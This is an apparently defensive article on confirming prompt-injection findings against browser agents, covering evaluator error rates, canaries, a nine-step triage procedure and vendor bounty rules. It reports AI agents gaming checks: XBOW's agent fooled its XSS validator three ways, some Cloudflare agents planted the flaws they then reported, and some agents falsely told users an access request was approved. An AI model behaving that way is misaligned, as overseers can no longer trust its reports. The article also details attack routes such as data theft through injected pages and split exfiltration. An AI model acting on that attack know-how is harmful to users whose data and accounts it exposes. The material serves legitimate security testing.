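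Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, but 20 of the successes and 38 of the failures can't be scored. Even an evaluator that scores the rest perfectly will report only 30 successes, or 3.0% instead of the true 5.0%. Excluding the 58 unscoreable attempts from the total raises the rate only to 3.2% (30 of 942). Reporting a range is more accurate, since the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0%, if all 58 failed, to 8.8%, if all 58 succeeded.

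Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found an extreme case in which the model server had rejected every request and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. They point out that this rewards a defence for making the server reject requests. A similar error occurs when an attack never reaches the agent. This happened to 39 of the 43 payloads in the benchmark that Shaw audited, but each still counted as an attack.

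Noumi and colleagues propose three verdicts in place of two:

- *Unscoreable*: the run failed, the provider blocked the reply, the evaluator can't read that type of content, or the budget ran out before the judge could see it. The verdict also applies if the judge abstains or changes its answer when someone rewords the criteria.
- *Rejected*: the first scorer didn't flag the attempt, or the judge decided that the attack had failed.
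- *Confirmed*: both the scorer and the judge flagged it.

The last verdict, "confirmed", overstates how reliable these findings are. With the assumed error rates and a prevalence of 0.5%, 89% of confirmed findings would be false.

Their treatment of blocked replies also needs adjusting for browser agents. An agent may send the user's files to a stranger before the provider cuts off its final message, and a state check can still establish what happened. If the product's own safeguard blocks the action in time, the scanner should record a failed attack. It should mark a run "unscoreable" only if the outcome remains unknown.

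Some tools separate these cases. DefectDojo, a system for tracking security findings, imports PyRIT's undetermined results for a person to read and labels infrastructure errors as showing nothing about the target. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, excludes unscored results from its averages but reports how many there were, according to the institute's *Scoring Policy*. Readers can work out the range from that count.

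### What a team has to measure

A team needs to measure its evaluator's sensitivity and false-positive rate on runs of its own agent, rather than take them from someone else's scanner, by having people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs. A single accuracy figure, such as the 72% that Erez and colleagues found for Garak's default evaluators, isn't enough, because an evaluator that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate when 0.5% of attacks succeed.

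The labels apply only to the configuration that the team tested. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT treats a scorer with a different model, prompt or temperature as a new scorer with its own results. The order of the evidence may also matter. Bounite and Iklassov tested seven judges that approve or block an agent's actions, and six changed their decision on 17% to 91% of cases when they saw the same evidence in a different order.

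For a two-stage system, the team should measure the judge on attempts that the first scorer has flagged. The judge's measured rates then include the effect of any shared errors, so the team can multiply the two stages' rates without assuming independence. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 flagged attempts that were actually failures, and the judge would have to score all of them correctly. The team also has to investigate a sample of unscoreable runs, by hand or with state checks, to learn how many were successes.

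Once it knows both error rates, the team can estimate the true attack success rate from the reported one:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{ASR} - \phi}{\eta - \phi}$$

In the first example, this gives (33% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 5%. For a hardened target, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, the scorer would report 30.3%. A team that assumed a false-positive rate of 29% instead of 30% would then estimate a true rate of 2.1%, and a team that assumed 31% would get a negative estimate.

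## How to confirm that a finding is a real vulnerability

Someone has to check each reported finding, because correcting a success rate for the evaluator's errors doesn't show which findings are real. The most reliable checks don't depend on a model to judge the finding. Dolan-Gavitt described several in 2025 for XBOW, a company whose AI agents search ordinary web applications for flaws. Most can be adapted to browser agents.

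### Canaries and replayed evidence

XBOW's simplest check uses a canary, a string that nobody could guess. The tester puts it somewhere an attacker should never reach, such as a file outside the web server's public folder, a database table, an internal server or another user's private profile. If the attacking agent can produce the string, it has probably gained access it shouldn't have.

XBOW can't plant anything in other people's applications, so the agent has to submit evidence that an ordinary program replays. To prove XSS, the agent submits a web address. The program opens it in a browser and checks that a dialog box with an agreed message appears on the target's site. To prove SQL injection, the agent submits one request that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. The program sends both and times the replies. The program applies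 the same test even when the agent adapts its requests to an unusual application.

XBOW used these checks on software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged applications. It started with about 25 million repositories, selected those that looked like realistic web applications, planted canaries in them and attacked each one 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, nearly half of them reflected XSS, and 22 had received CVE numbers. Someone still had to find the maintainers and send reports for about 650 more issues. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's tool topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws, with 285 reported vulnerabilities. Despite the talk's title, none of these figures is a measured false-positive rate,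 because they count the vulnerabilities XBOW reported, not the reports that maintainers rejected.

Validation by a model seems to achieve much less. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a bug-hunting bot whose builders added a second bot solely to disprove its findings. The share of findings that were false fell from 80% to 60%. If the second bot kept every real finding, it removed five of every eight false ones.

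### How agents fool the checks

An agent may pass a check without finding a vulnerability. XBOW's agent did this three times with the XSS check. It submitted an address that itself ran a script, which worked because the validator didn't check what kind of address it was opening. It altered the browser's history, which was possible because the developers had switched off the same-origin policy in the validator's browser. It also exploited a rule that accepted a message in the browser's log instead of a dialog box.

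Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports similar behaviour from agents that search the company's own source code. Some edited the code to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs every exploit against an untouched copy of the code. It also makes the agent state who the attacker is and which boundary the exploit crosses. This requirement filters out findings that are true but aren't vulnerabilities, such as a user with permission to write to a database being able to write to it.

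Canaries are harder to fake because an agent can't predict a random string, but the agent may find the string without exploiting anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied security puzzles in which an agent has to recover a hidden string called a flag. Only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, came with a demonstrated exploit. In other cases, the agent had read a flag that was already exposed, worked it out by reasoning or remembered it from training data.

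If the canary is a new random string, the testing system can't have memorized it but could still come across it by accident. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* therefore advises testers to confirm that the test account can't read the canary, to keep it out of logs, error messages and shared source code, and to replace it after each test. XBOW gives the testing system only the canary's location and its hash, which can confirm a match without revealing the string.

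Even a canary that works perfectly can't show whether the product was meant to allow the access. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage devices whose web interface is designed to let users read any file on the device. The validation program will correctly confirm that the agent read the planted file, but deciding whether this is a flaw requires knowing what the product is for.

He also found it difficult to automatically validate business-logic flaws, in which an application works as programmed but breaks its own intended rules. Testers can validate some of these flaws by planting canaries by hand. For complex cases, XBOW has since switched from a fixed test to comparing findings with a generated threat model (Ciccone, 2026, *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*). These findings are therefore validated without the independence from a model's opinion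 that makes canaries useful.

### What counts as proof for each attack on a browser agent

Testers of browser agents have an advantage over XBOW because they usually control both the victim's accounts and the attacker's server. They can plant canaries in the accounts and watch for them on the server. The table lists suitable evidence for the main attack classes.

| Attack | What the tester prepares | Proof that it worked |
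|---|---|---|
| Theft of private data | A canary on a private page of the test account | The canary appears in the attacker's server log, or anywhere else the attacker can read |
| Forged action | A copy of the account's records from before the run | A comparison shows a new or changed record, such as an order or a transfer |
| Visit to the attacker's page | An address used only in that run | The server log contains a request for that address |
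| Silent login | A note of which account the browser is using | After the run, the site reports that the attacker's account is signed in |
| Polluted history or memory | A copy of the stored history and memory | A planted entry is there after the run |
| Access to the local machine | A canary in a file, and a log of programs that start | The canary leaves the machine, or an unexpected program starts |
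| Misleading summary | A specific false claim in the payload | No automatic proof, although a program can check whether the claim appears |
| Bad purchase | A task with one correct choice | The order record shows what the agent bought, but not always whether it was a bad choice |

The number of data-theft attacks that count as successful depends heavily on the evidence required. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to a malicious tool server, planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a second server to receive stolen data. They counted 2,113 successful attacks. The secret arrived at the receiving server in 255 of these (12.1%). In another 487 (23.0%), the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the other 1,371 (64.9%), the only evidence was an action the agent had taken for the attacker, such as calling a tool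 or reading the planted file.

The 12% figure may understate how many attacks would have worked in practice. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases, the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the call but sent nothing on, so no secret could have reached the receiving server. Testers who want proof of theft need to use tools that can send data to that server.

A search for the exact canary can also miss a real theft. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting the secret across several requests reduced the leakage detectable in any single request by 73%. The tester's program therefore has to combine the requests from each run and decode common formats before searching. It should also search the other channels that auditors have exploited, such as name lookups and search queries.

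The service that receives a forged action is the best place to record it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether a note on one site could make a browser agent grant a third party access to the user's account on another. Hossen also tested whether the agent would register a webhook, an address to which a service sends copies of an account's events. The test server recorded every approval and registration. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs.

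Hossen then added a check that made the server reject these requests. In 2 of the 53 runs where the server rejected an access request, the agent still told the user that the access had been approved. A tester relying on the agent's reply would have wrongly reported both attacks as successful.

A database comparison works best if the account starts from the same saved state each time. Chen and colleagues built this reset into DTap, their platform of simulated services. Some records, such as the time of the last login, still change in every run. XBOW solved a similar problem in its test for cache poisoning, an attack that makes a website store a bad page and serve it to other visitors. Its program first sends the same harmless request ten times and discards any responses that vary. Testers of browser agents could run the task several times without a payload and ignore the fields that change.

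*IPI-proxy* (2026) describes a tool that inserts payloads into real web pages on their way to the agent. The tool records a confirmed data theft when the agent contacts a tracking address. Unless the request contains a canary, it shows only that the agent contacted the address, not that data was stolen.

Misleading summaries and bad purchases require human judgement. A program can find a planted false claim in a summary, but the summary may mention the claim to warn the user. Reviewers can judge this more fairly if they don't know which runs contained the payload. For purchases, the tester can set a task with one right answer, such as buying the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres. The order record then shows whether the agent chose correctly, and runs without the payload show how often it chooses wrongly without an attack.

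Checks written in ordinary code can be wrong too, as Saban's outdated bank balance showed. Testers can catch such errors by carrying out some attacks by hand, making others fail on purpose, and seeing whether the check gives the right verdict. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests an agent benchmark's scoring program against known answers like these. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checked only positive verdicts. It repeated 100 reported successes by hand on fresh copies of the software, and all 100 were real. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3.6% of such findings are false, but this doesn't show how many real flaws the scoring program missed.

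### A triage procedure

Proving that an effect occurred satisfies only part of the earlier working definition of a successful exploit. The nine steps below cover the whole definition, and each rules out a particular kind of false finding.

1. **Keep the full trace.** Save the pages as the agent received them, its actions and replies, the server logs, and the exact model, version and settings. Without these, nobody can rule out a canary that leaked by accident or an effect left over from an earlier run. The agent's transcript may not be enough. Shaikh and Montaruli also needed the malicious server's log, because several agent frameworks had disguised the names of tools in the transcript.

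2. **Set aside runs that can't be scored.** This removes findings based on crashes and error pages, and it is the purpose of the "unscoreable" verdict that Noumi and colleagues propose. In Hossen's webhook experiments, 16 of 93 attempts ended before the agent received its task because the browser had failed to start. These failures aren't always obvious. Cloudflare found that errors from a model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so its system recorded empty runs as completed ones.

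3. **Look for the effect outside the model.** Use the evidence in the table above. This removes refusals that quote the payload, plans the agent never carried out and false reports of success. It also finds attacks that the reply conceals. Lan and colleagues found that checks on the agent's output missed 95% of successful attacks.

4. **Do a control run.** Repeat the task without the payload and change nothing else. This removes effects that the agent or website would have produced anyway. The control must leave the harmful action possible. None of Hossen's 92 control runs led to an unauthorised action, but in 72 of them the page also lacked the link to the approval screen. The other 20, which kept the link to the settings page, are better evidence.

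5. **Repeat both versions.** This removes coincidences. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, and 93.5% of the 9,720 combinations of framework, model and attack gave the same verdict both times. The overall success rate barely changed, so roughly as many verdicts must have changed from success to failure as the other way. Up to about 320 of the 2,113 findings, or 15%, may therefore not have recurred.

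6. **Check that an attacker could place the payload under default settings.** This removes findings that depend on the tester's special access. A tool like the one in *IPI-proxy* can insert text anywhere in a page, whereas a real attacker may be able to post only a comment. The test site may also be less strict than the real one. Hossen's server approved access without asking for a password again, which some real services would do.

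7. **Check that the user had not authorised the effect.** This removes cases where the agent did what the user asked. The tester should write down what the task permits before the run, including names and amounts. In one of Hossen's tests, the user authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of eight. A record that said only "the user permits access" would have missed the error.

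8. **Group findings by root cause.** This stops one flaw from counting as many. Cloudflare's test is whether a single fix would close several findings, and it removed 5,442 duplicates from a pool of 13,841. "The model obeyed text on a page" is too broad a cause for a browser agent, since it would cover nearly every injection. "The agent can submit a form on another site without asking" is specific enough to fix.

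9. **Retest after the fix.** If the effect persists, the fix is incomplete or the diagnosis was wrong. The tester should also confirm that the agent can still do the user's task.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), an audit of AI-generated tests for known software flaws, provides evidence for steps 4 and 9. When Chen gave harmless input to 19 tests that had reported a flaw, 7 reported it again. In a group of 30 tests, 20 gave the same signal on software in which developers had fixed the flaw. One of those 20 crashed an encryption library by passing it an empty value. This would crash any version, so the test never triggered the flaw it was supposed to demonstrate. Nearly all the tests came from a single benchmark, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

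The pages used for a retest can affect the result. Hossen tried to stop the access attack by instructing Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Successful attacks fell from 10 out of 10 to 1 out of 10 on pages whose addresses and code labelled the parties' roles, but only to 7 out of 10 on pages without those labels. A developer who retested only on the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated how well the fix worked.

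### How much repetition is enough

Suppose an attack succeeds in 6 of 20 runs with the payload, and the same effect never occurs in 20 control runs. If the payload made no difference, the six successes would be equally likely to fall on any six of the 40 runs. The probability that all six would be runs with the payload is:

$$p = \frac{\binom{20}{6}}{\binom{40}{6}} \approx 0.01$$

This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and a p-value of 0.01 is strong evidence that the payload caused the effect. If the effect also occurs in 4 of the 20 control runs, the p-value rises to about 0.36, and the payload may have done nothing.

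The 20 runs shouldn't include the one that produced the original finding. The scanner reported that run because it succeeded, so counting it would bias the result.

Confirming a leak takes much less repetition with a canary, a random string placed in a private page. The string has practically no chance of reaching the attacker's server by coincidence, so a single arrival proves a leak. Control runs are then needed only to confirm that the leak doesn't happen without the payload, and further repeats measure how often the attack works.

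### A worked batch

Suppose a scan of a browser agent reports 100 findings. The team applies the first seven steps and classifies each finding as rejected, unproven or still under consideration.

| Step | Rejected | Unproven | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full trace | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| 2. Unscoreable runs | 0 | 8 | 88 |
| 3. Effect outside the model | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 4. Control run | 9 | 0 | 33 |
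| 5. Repeats | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| 6. Attacker's access | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| 7. User's authorisation | 3 | 0 | 14 |

The team sets aside 12 findings in the first two steps because nobody can establish what happened. In step 3, it rejects 36 that are refusals, quotations or false claims by the agent. In 10 others, the agent started on the attacker's goal but didn't finish, so these are unproven.

Nine effects also occur in the control runs. For example, the test shop signs up every customer for its newsletter, with or without the payload. The team inspects the shop's code to confirm this, because one matching control run could be a coincidence.

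The team then runs each of the remaining 33 findings 20 times with the payload and 20 times without it. Five never recur, and six give unclear results, such as six successes with the payload and four without. These 11 results don't prove that the payloads are harmless, so the team marks the findings unproven. With 33 findings to test, a significance threshold of 0.05 could let one or two useless payloads through by chance. The team therefore uses 0.02, which requires at least six successes with the payload when there are none without it.

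Five of the surviving attacks require the attacker to edit the shop's own checkout page. In three more, the user had told the agent to follow the advice in the reviews. Excluding these eight leaves 14 confirmed findings, which step 8 reduces to four root causes. Nine findings come from the agent's ability to send private data to a new site without asking, three from its ability to submit forms in the user's accounts, one from sign-in links, and one from access to local files.

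After the developers fix all four, three of the attacks fail in every one of 20 runs. The sign-in attack still succeeds in 7 of 20, so the developers have to look at it again.

At least 14% of the scanner's findings were therefore real, and if all 33 unproven findings were real too, the figure would be 47%. The repeats took 1,320 runs, whereas repeating all 100 findings at the start would have taken 4,000. Steps 6 and 7 are mostly reading, so a team with a small budget could do them before the repeats. In this batch, that would have saved at least 320 runs.

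### Findings that are plausible but unproven

Stricter validation removes more false findings but also discards more real ones. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this with a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. A validator can require a request that returns one standard system file, which lets in more false positives. Or it can require a script that returns whichever file the tester names, which is much better proof but rejects more real flaws.

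Repeated runs involve the same trade-off. In the worked batch, an attack that works 30% of the time has only a 58% chance of producing the six successes it needs, even if the effect never occurs in the control runs. For an attack that works 10% of the time, the chance is about 1%, but such an attack is still dangerous if the attacker can target many users. With 100 runs of each version, the chance of confirming it rises to about 94%, so a team should do extra runs for findings that could cause serious harm. Where possible, the team should also redesign the test around a canary, so that one success is enough.

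The 33 unproven findings should go on a separate list that records what evidence is missing. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working exploit as fake, but it has a "needs repro" category for plausible findings that someone has to reproduce by hand. When an agent lacks something it needs for a test, such as a particular operating system, it adds a request to a shared wishlist, and the system reruns the task once a person supplies the missing item. Browser-agent testers could do the same for a run that stopped because the test shop had no working payment page.

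*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) records where each failed attack stalled and doesn't treat the failure as proof of security. If the product's own safeguard blocked the action, a team can test that safeguard directly. If the agent got lost on the page, the attack may work on a more capable model, so the team should try it again after each model update.

Some unproven findings justify a fix without further testing. If an agent tried to send a private file to a stranger and failed only because the connection timed out, requiring the user to confirm such transfers may take less work than reproducing the attack. The team should still record the finding as unproven and leave it out of the count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

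## What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors disagree about whether to act on a weakness that nobody has fully exploited. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their cross-origin findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publishing them. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla had not replied when the paper came out.

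According to the University of Washington, Perplexity later declined the report too, probably for the same reason as OpenAI, the lack of an end-to-end attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write on their project's website that OpenAI and Firefox declined for that reason, but in the same sentence they list Firefox among the vendors that never replied, so they most likely meant Perplexity.

The vendors' replies had little to do with how exposed their products were. Four products had the access needed for cross-origin theft, but of their vendors, only Google engaged with the report. The agents from Brave and Microsoft couldn't act on pages at the time, so those companies had less to fix. Microsoft had also helped fund the research.

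### Replies to completed attacks

A complete demonstration improves a researcher's chances but doesn't guarantee a fix. In BioShocking, LayerX's puzzle attack, all six agents handed over the planted credentials, so every vendor received much the same proof. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that OpenAI fixed the problem, while Perplexity closed the report without a fix. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the patch failed. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

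After Zenity showed that Comet could steal local files and take over a 1Password vault, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local file paths and improved its injection detection, according to BeyondMachines' *AI Agent Vulnerabilities Enable Hijacking in Perplexity Comet Browser*. 1Password added settings that stop agents from signing in to the vault automatically.

Trail of Bits also had working attacks that stole data, but the affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, which normally means agreeing privately on when to publish. They probably didn't refuse for lack of proof. In February 2026, Trail of Bits published a separate audit of Comet, which described four injection techniques that could extract a user's Gmail messages. Perplexity was working on those findings, according to *AI Browser Vulnerabilities Exposed* (2026).

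Vendors responded most favourably to the BragJack extension attacks. Trent reports that these attacks earned more than $20,000 in bounties. Google and Microsoft patched their browsers, and other vendors also paid. The attacks don't depend on persuading a model, which probably makes them easier to reproduce and classify.

Even when a vendor accepts a report, its fix may not last. AI CERTs recounts two attacks on Claude's Chrome extension. Koi Security reported the first in December 2025, and Anthropic released a partial fix in January. LayerX reported the second on 27 April 2026. According to CSO Online's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* (2026), Anthropic replied that it already knew about the flaw and would fix it. Anthropic released a new version on 6 May, but researchers soon bypassed it. Udinmwen's *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser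 extensions* (2026) reports that Manifold Security's attacks still worked in July, after several warnings to Anthropic. A vendor's claim to have fixed a flaw is therefore useful only with a version number and a retest.

Public records also omit some flaws that vendors accept. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them issued a public advisory or a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Comparisons of agents' security based on CVE counts will therefore miss such cases.

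### What the reward programmes require

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of abuse and safety risks that may not count as conventional security flaws. It covers prompt injection if a third party's text can make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. Researchers must also supply detailed step-by-step instructions, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*.

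For other harmful actions by an agent, the report must show "plausible and material harm". OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, as well as ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

The University of Washington report reached OpenAI before these rules came out, and it probably wouldn't have met the main requirement. However, OpenAI may, case by case, reward reports of other flaws that give a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy. A report on a missing barrier could qualify that way.

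Google has separate programmes for its AI products and for Chrome. The AI programme ranks reports mainly by their effect. Its top category is for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The article also lists data theft and prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered. The maximum reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for novelty and report quality. Rewards are highest for flagship products such as Search and Gemini.

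In December 2025, Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the security boundaries for agents in Chrome. That offer may be out of date because Google has since lowered Chrome payouts in response to AI-assisted bug hunting (SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*).

The two companies could judge the same report differently. An injection that works 30% of the time falls below OpenAI's threshold for data theft but could still show a breach of one of Chrome's boundaries. Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity are easier to judge by their actions. All three have acted on completed attacks, but only Microsoft is known to have engaged with the cross-origin report.

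### The case for requiring demonstrated harm

Models behave inconsistently, which is one reason for vendors to insist on a complete attack. A reviewer can't tell from a plausible argument and a single screenshot whether the attack would ever work on a real user. OpenAI had some grounds to doubt the cross-origin report because the researchers had used a simplified injection.

Another reason is the work that unproven reports create. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, such as the Go programming language. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

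Google had already tightened the programme's rules in March (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some AI-written reports included an invented way to trigger the flaw, and others described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that an attacker could never reach. Google responded by requiring stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for certain minor flaws. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one in July after a similar flood of reports (Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

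"The vast majority" describes only automated submissions to one programme and is not a precise figure. In an article linked from the podcast *Episode 174*, the bounty platform Intigriti maintains that the share of valid reports has stayed constant. Both accounts could be right, because Google's open-source code is unusually easy to scan with AI, and reviewers can be overwhelmed even if the share of valid reports doesn't change. If one report in five is valid and the total triples, the number of invalid reports triples too.

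Report volume is growing on some bug bounty platforms. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). HackenProof now sorts 70% of its submissions automatically. This saves time, but automated reviewers can make the same mistakes as a scanner's judge, and wrongly rejecting a report may leave a real flaw unfixed.

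Using AI doesn't make a report invalid. *we built a hackbot* (Thacker, 2026) describes an AI agent that found 126 bugs in five months. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 XSS flaws in the company's web applications. These examples and the figures above mostly concern ordinary software, so they can't be used to estimate what share of reports about browser agents is invalid. But they support judging a report by its proof rather than by who or what wrote it.

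### The case for treating a missing barrier as a vulnerability

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that a browser shouldn't rely on its model to resist every injection. Researchers keep finding new ones, and OpenAI has acknowledged that model-level protection can't be perfect. If only the model stops a page from stealing another site's data, the next successful injection will expose that data. Engineers can add a barrier outside the model and verify that it always works.

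Browser security already includes defences that limit the damage when an earlier defence fails. Chrome's Site Isolation, for example, puts different sites in separate processes so that an attacker who takes over one process can't easily read another site's data. Parker describes a compromised agent with unrestricted access as "effectively a Site Isolation bypass", and Google's proposed remedy limits each task to a set of relevant origins. The full design has separate lists of sites that the agent may read and sites where it may also act, but the first version was simpler.

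Google has also paid for flaws that depend on an earlier compromise. An older version of Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $500 to $5,000 for same-origin bypasses that required the attacker to control a renderer, the process that displays web pages. Reporters evidently didn't also have to find a way to take over the renderer. A missing barrier around an agent is similar, except that the earlier compromise is a successful prompt injection.

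Users often want information to cross between sites. An agent that copies ingredients from a recipe into a shopping cart has to read from one origin and write to another, and blocking this would make the product useless for such tasks. A vulnerability report should therefore name a restriction that the vendor could enforce without preventing the user's task, such as hiding an unrelated advertisement from the agent while it summarises a page.

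The table applies both views to the products as the University of Washington team found them in early 2026.

| Product | Relevant access | Vulnerable if harm must be demonstrated? | Vulnerable if a missing barrier is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Reads frames from other origins and types into pages | Disputed, because the theft used a simplified injection | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet | Reads frames from other origins and types into pages | Not yet, because the team had no working injection | Yes |
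| Edge with Copilot | Reads tabs from other origins but can't act on pages | No | Doubtful, without a known way to send the data out |
| Firefox AI Mode | Reads neither frames nor other tabs, and can't act on pages | No | No |

Requiring a demonstration is a poor test for Gemini, Claude and Comet, because these agents had the same access whether or not researchers found an injection. By August, Zenity had taken over all three.

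The answer for Atlas is also weak. LayerX had disclosed BioShocking by January 2026, so OpenAI had good reason to think that a real injection could exploit cross-site access. OpenAI's fix may have addressed the immediate problem, but if it only made the model better at recognising the trick, other attacks could still use that access.

The view that a missing barrier is itself a vulnerability is less convincing for Edge, because an attacker who can get the agent to read every tab also needs a way to get the data out. Microsoft would still have been wise to record the weakness, since it could become a serious flaw if the agent later gains the ability to act on pages.

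A reasonable rule is to assume that the model obeys the attacker, then ask whether the product's default settings would allow the harm. If they would, the missing barrier is a vulnerability. An exploit succeeds only when someone produces the unauthorised effect. A vendor could pay less for a vulnerability alone than for a successful exploit, much as Google's extension programme did.

This rule need not overwhelm reviewers, because a researcher can prove what an agent has access to without a payload. In the test with Alice's animals, a reviewer only had to load two harmless pages and ask the agent a question. Each vulnerability report would have to include a similar test, which would rule out reports that rely on invented triggers or unreachable code.

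### Severity when an attack works only some of the time

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, has no field for a success rate. Version 3.1 calculates how easily someone can exploit a flaw as follows:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors are numbers for the attack's route (*AV*), its complexity (*AC*), the privileges the attacker needs (*PR*) and whether a user has to act (*UI*). Complexity has only two values, 0.77 for low and 0.44 for high. High complexity means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which reasonably describes an attack on a model that follows the attacker's instructions only some of the time.

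Suppose a page steals private data from another site when the user asks for a summary. The attack comes over the network (0.85), needs no privileges (0.85) and depends on the user's request (0.62). If the theft exposes all of the data at risk and affects a system beyond the agent itself, its impact value is 3.99. The overall score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 and rounded up:

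| Complexity | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.84 | 7.4 | High |
| High | 1.62 | 6.1 | Medium |

The scorer has to choose one row, so an attack that works 40% of the time and one that works 1% of the time could both get 6.1. CVSS version 4.0 separates complexity from "attack requirements", which cover attacks that may need several attempts against one target, but this metric also has only two values. The best solution is to report the success rate and the number of attempts beside the score.

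An attack that rarely works can still reach many victims, but it would not meet OpenAI's 50% threshold. In Anthropic's July browser test of Opus 5, attacks worked about 43% of the time on average in the scenarios where any succeeded, which is also below that threshold.

The threshold makes reports quicker to check. If an attack works half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. At a 5% success rate, the reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. But a vendor that wants to know about less reliable attacks could accept a leaked canary as proof instead of requiring a minimum success rate.

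Researchers and reviewers are likely to disagree about an attack whose success rate is close to the 50% threshold. If the true rate is exactly 50%, a reviewer who makes ten attempts has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. To show convincingly that the rate is above 50%, a researcher would need about 15 successes in 20 runs, since an attack with a 50% success rate has only about a 2% chance of doing that well. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many runs it expects.

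### What to put in a report

A good report lets the vendor repeat the attack without having to guess any of the conditions. For a browser agent, it should contain:

- **The configuration.** Give the product, version, model if known, operating system, date, mode and permission settings. The report should also state which accounts the user had signed in to.
- **The user's exact request.** This lets the vendor judge whether the user authorised the action.
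- **The attacker's position.** Explain what the attacker can edit, such as a comment or an advertisement, and what the attack assumes about the victim's browser.
- **Working test pages.** Roesner and Kohlbrenner published theirs with placeholder addresses and explained that the pages must run on two separate domains. If a reviewer put both on one domain, there would be no cross-origin access to test.
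- **Numbered steps and all the results.** Give the number of successes and attempts with and without the payload, including failures, and say whether each attempt began in a fresh chat. A recording helps if the vendor updates the model before trying to reproduce the attack.
- **Evidence of the effect.** Include the server log or account record, and the confirmation prompts that the user saw and approved. Use test accounts and planted secrets so that the report doesn't expose anyone's private data.
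- **The missing restriction and a possible fix.** Say what the browser should have prevented, such as sending another site's data through the page's form, and how it could do so.

A researcher who has only part of the attack should say so at the start of the report. In the cross-origin case, the researcher could write that the agent reads the embedded frame in 20 of 20 runs and submits the form when the user asks, but that no injection has yet made it do both. The vendor can then verify the access immediately and decide whether to block it before someone finds an injection that works.
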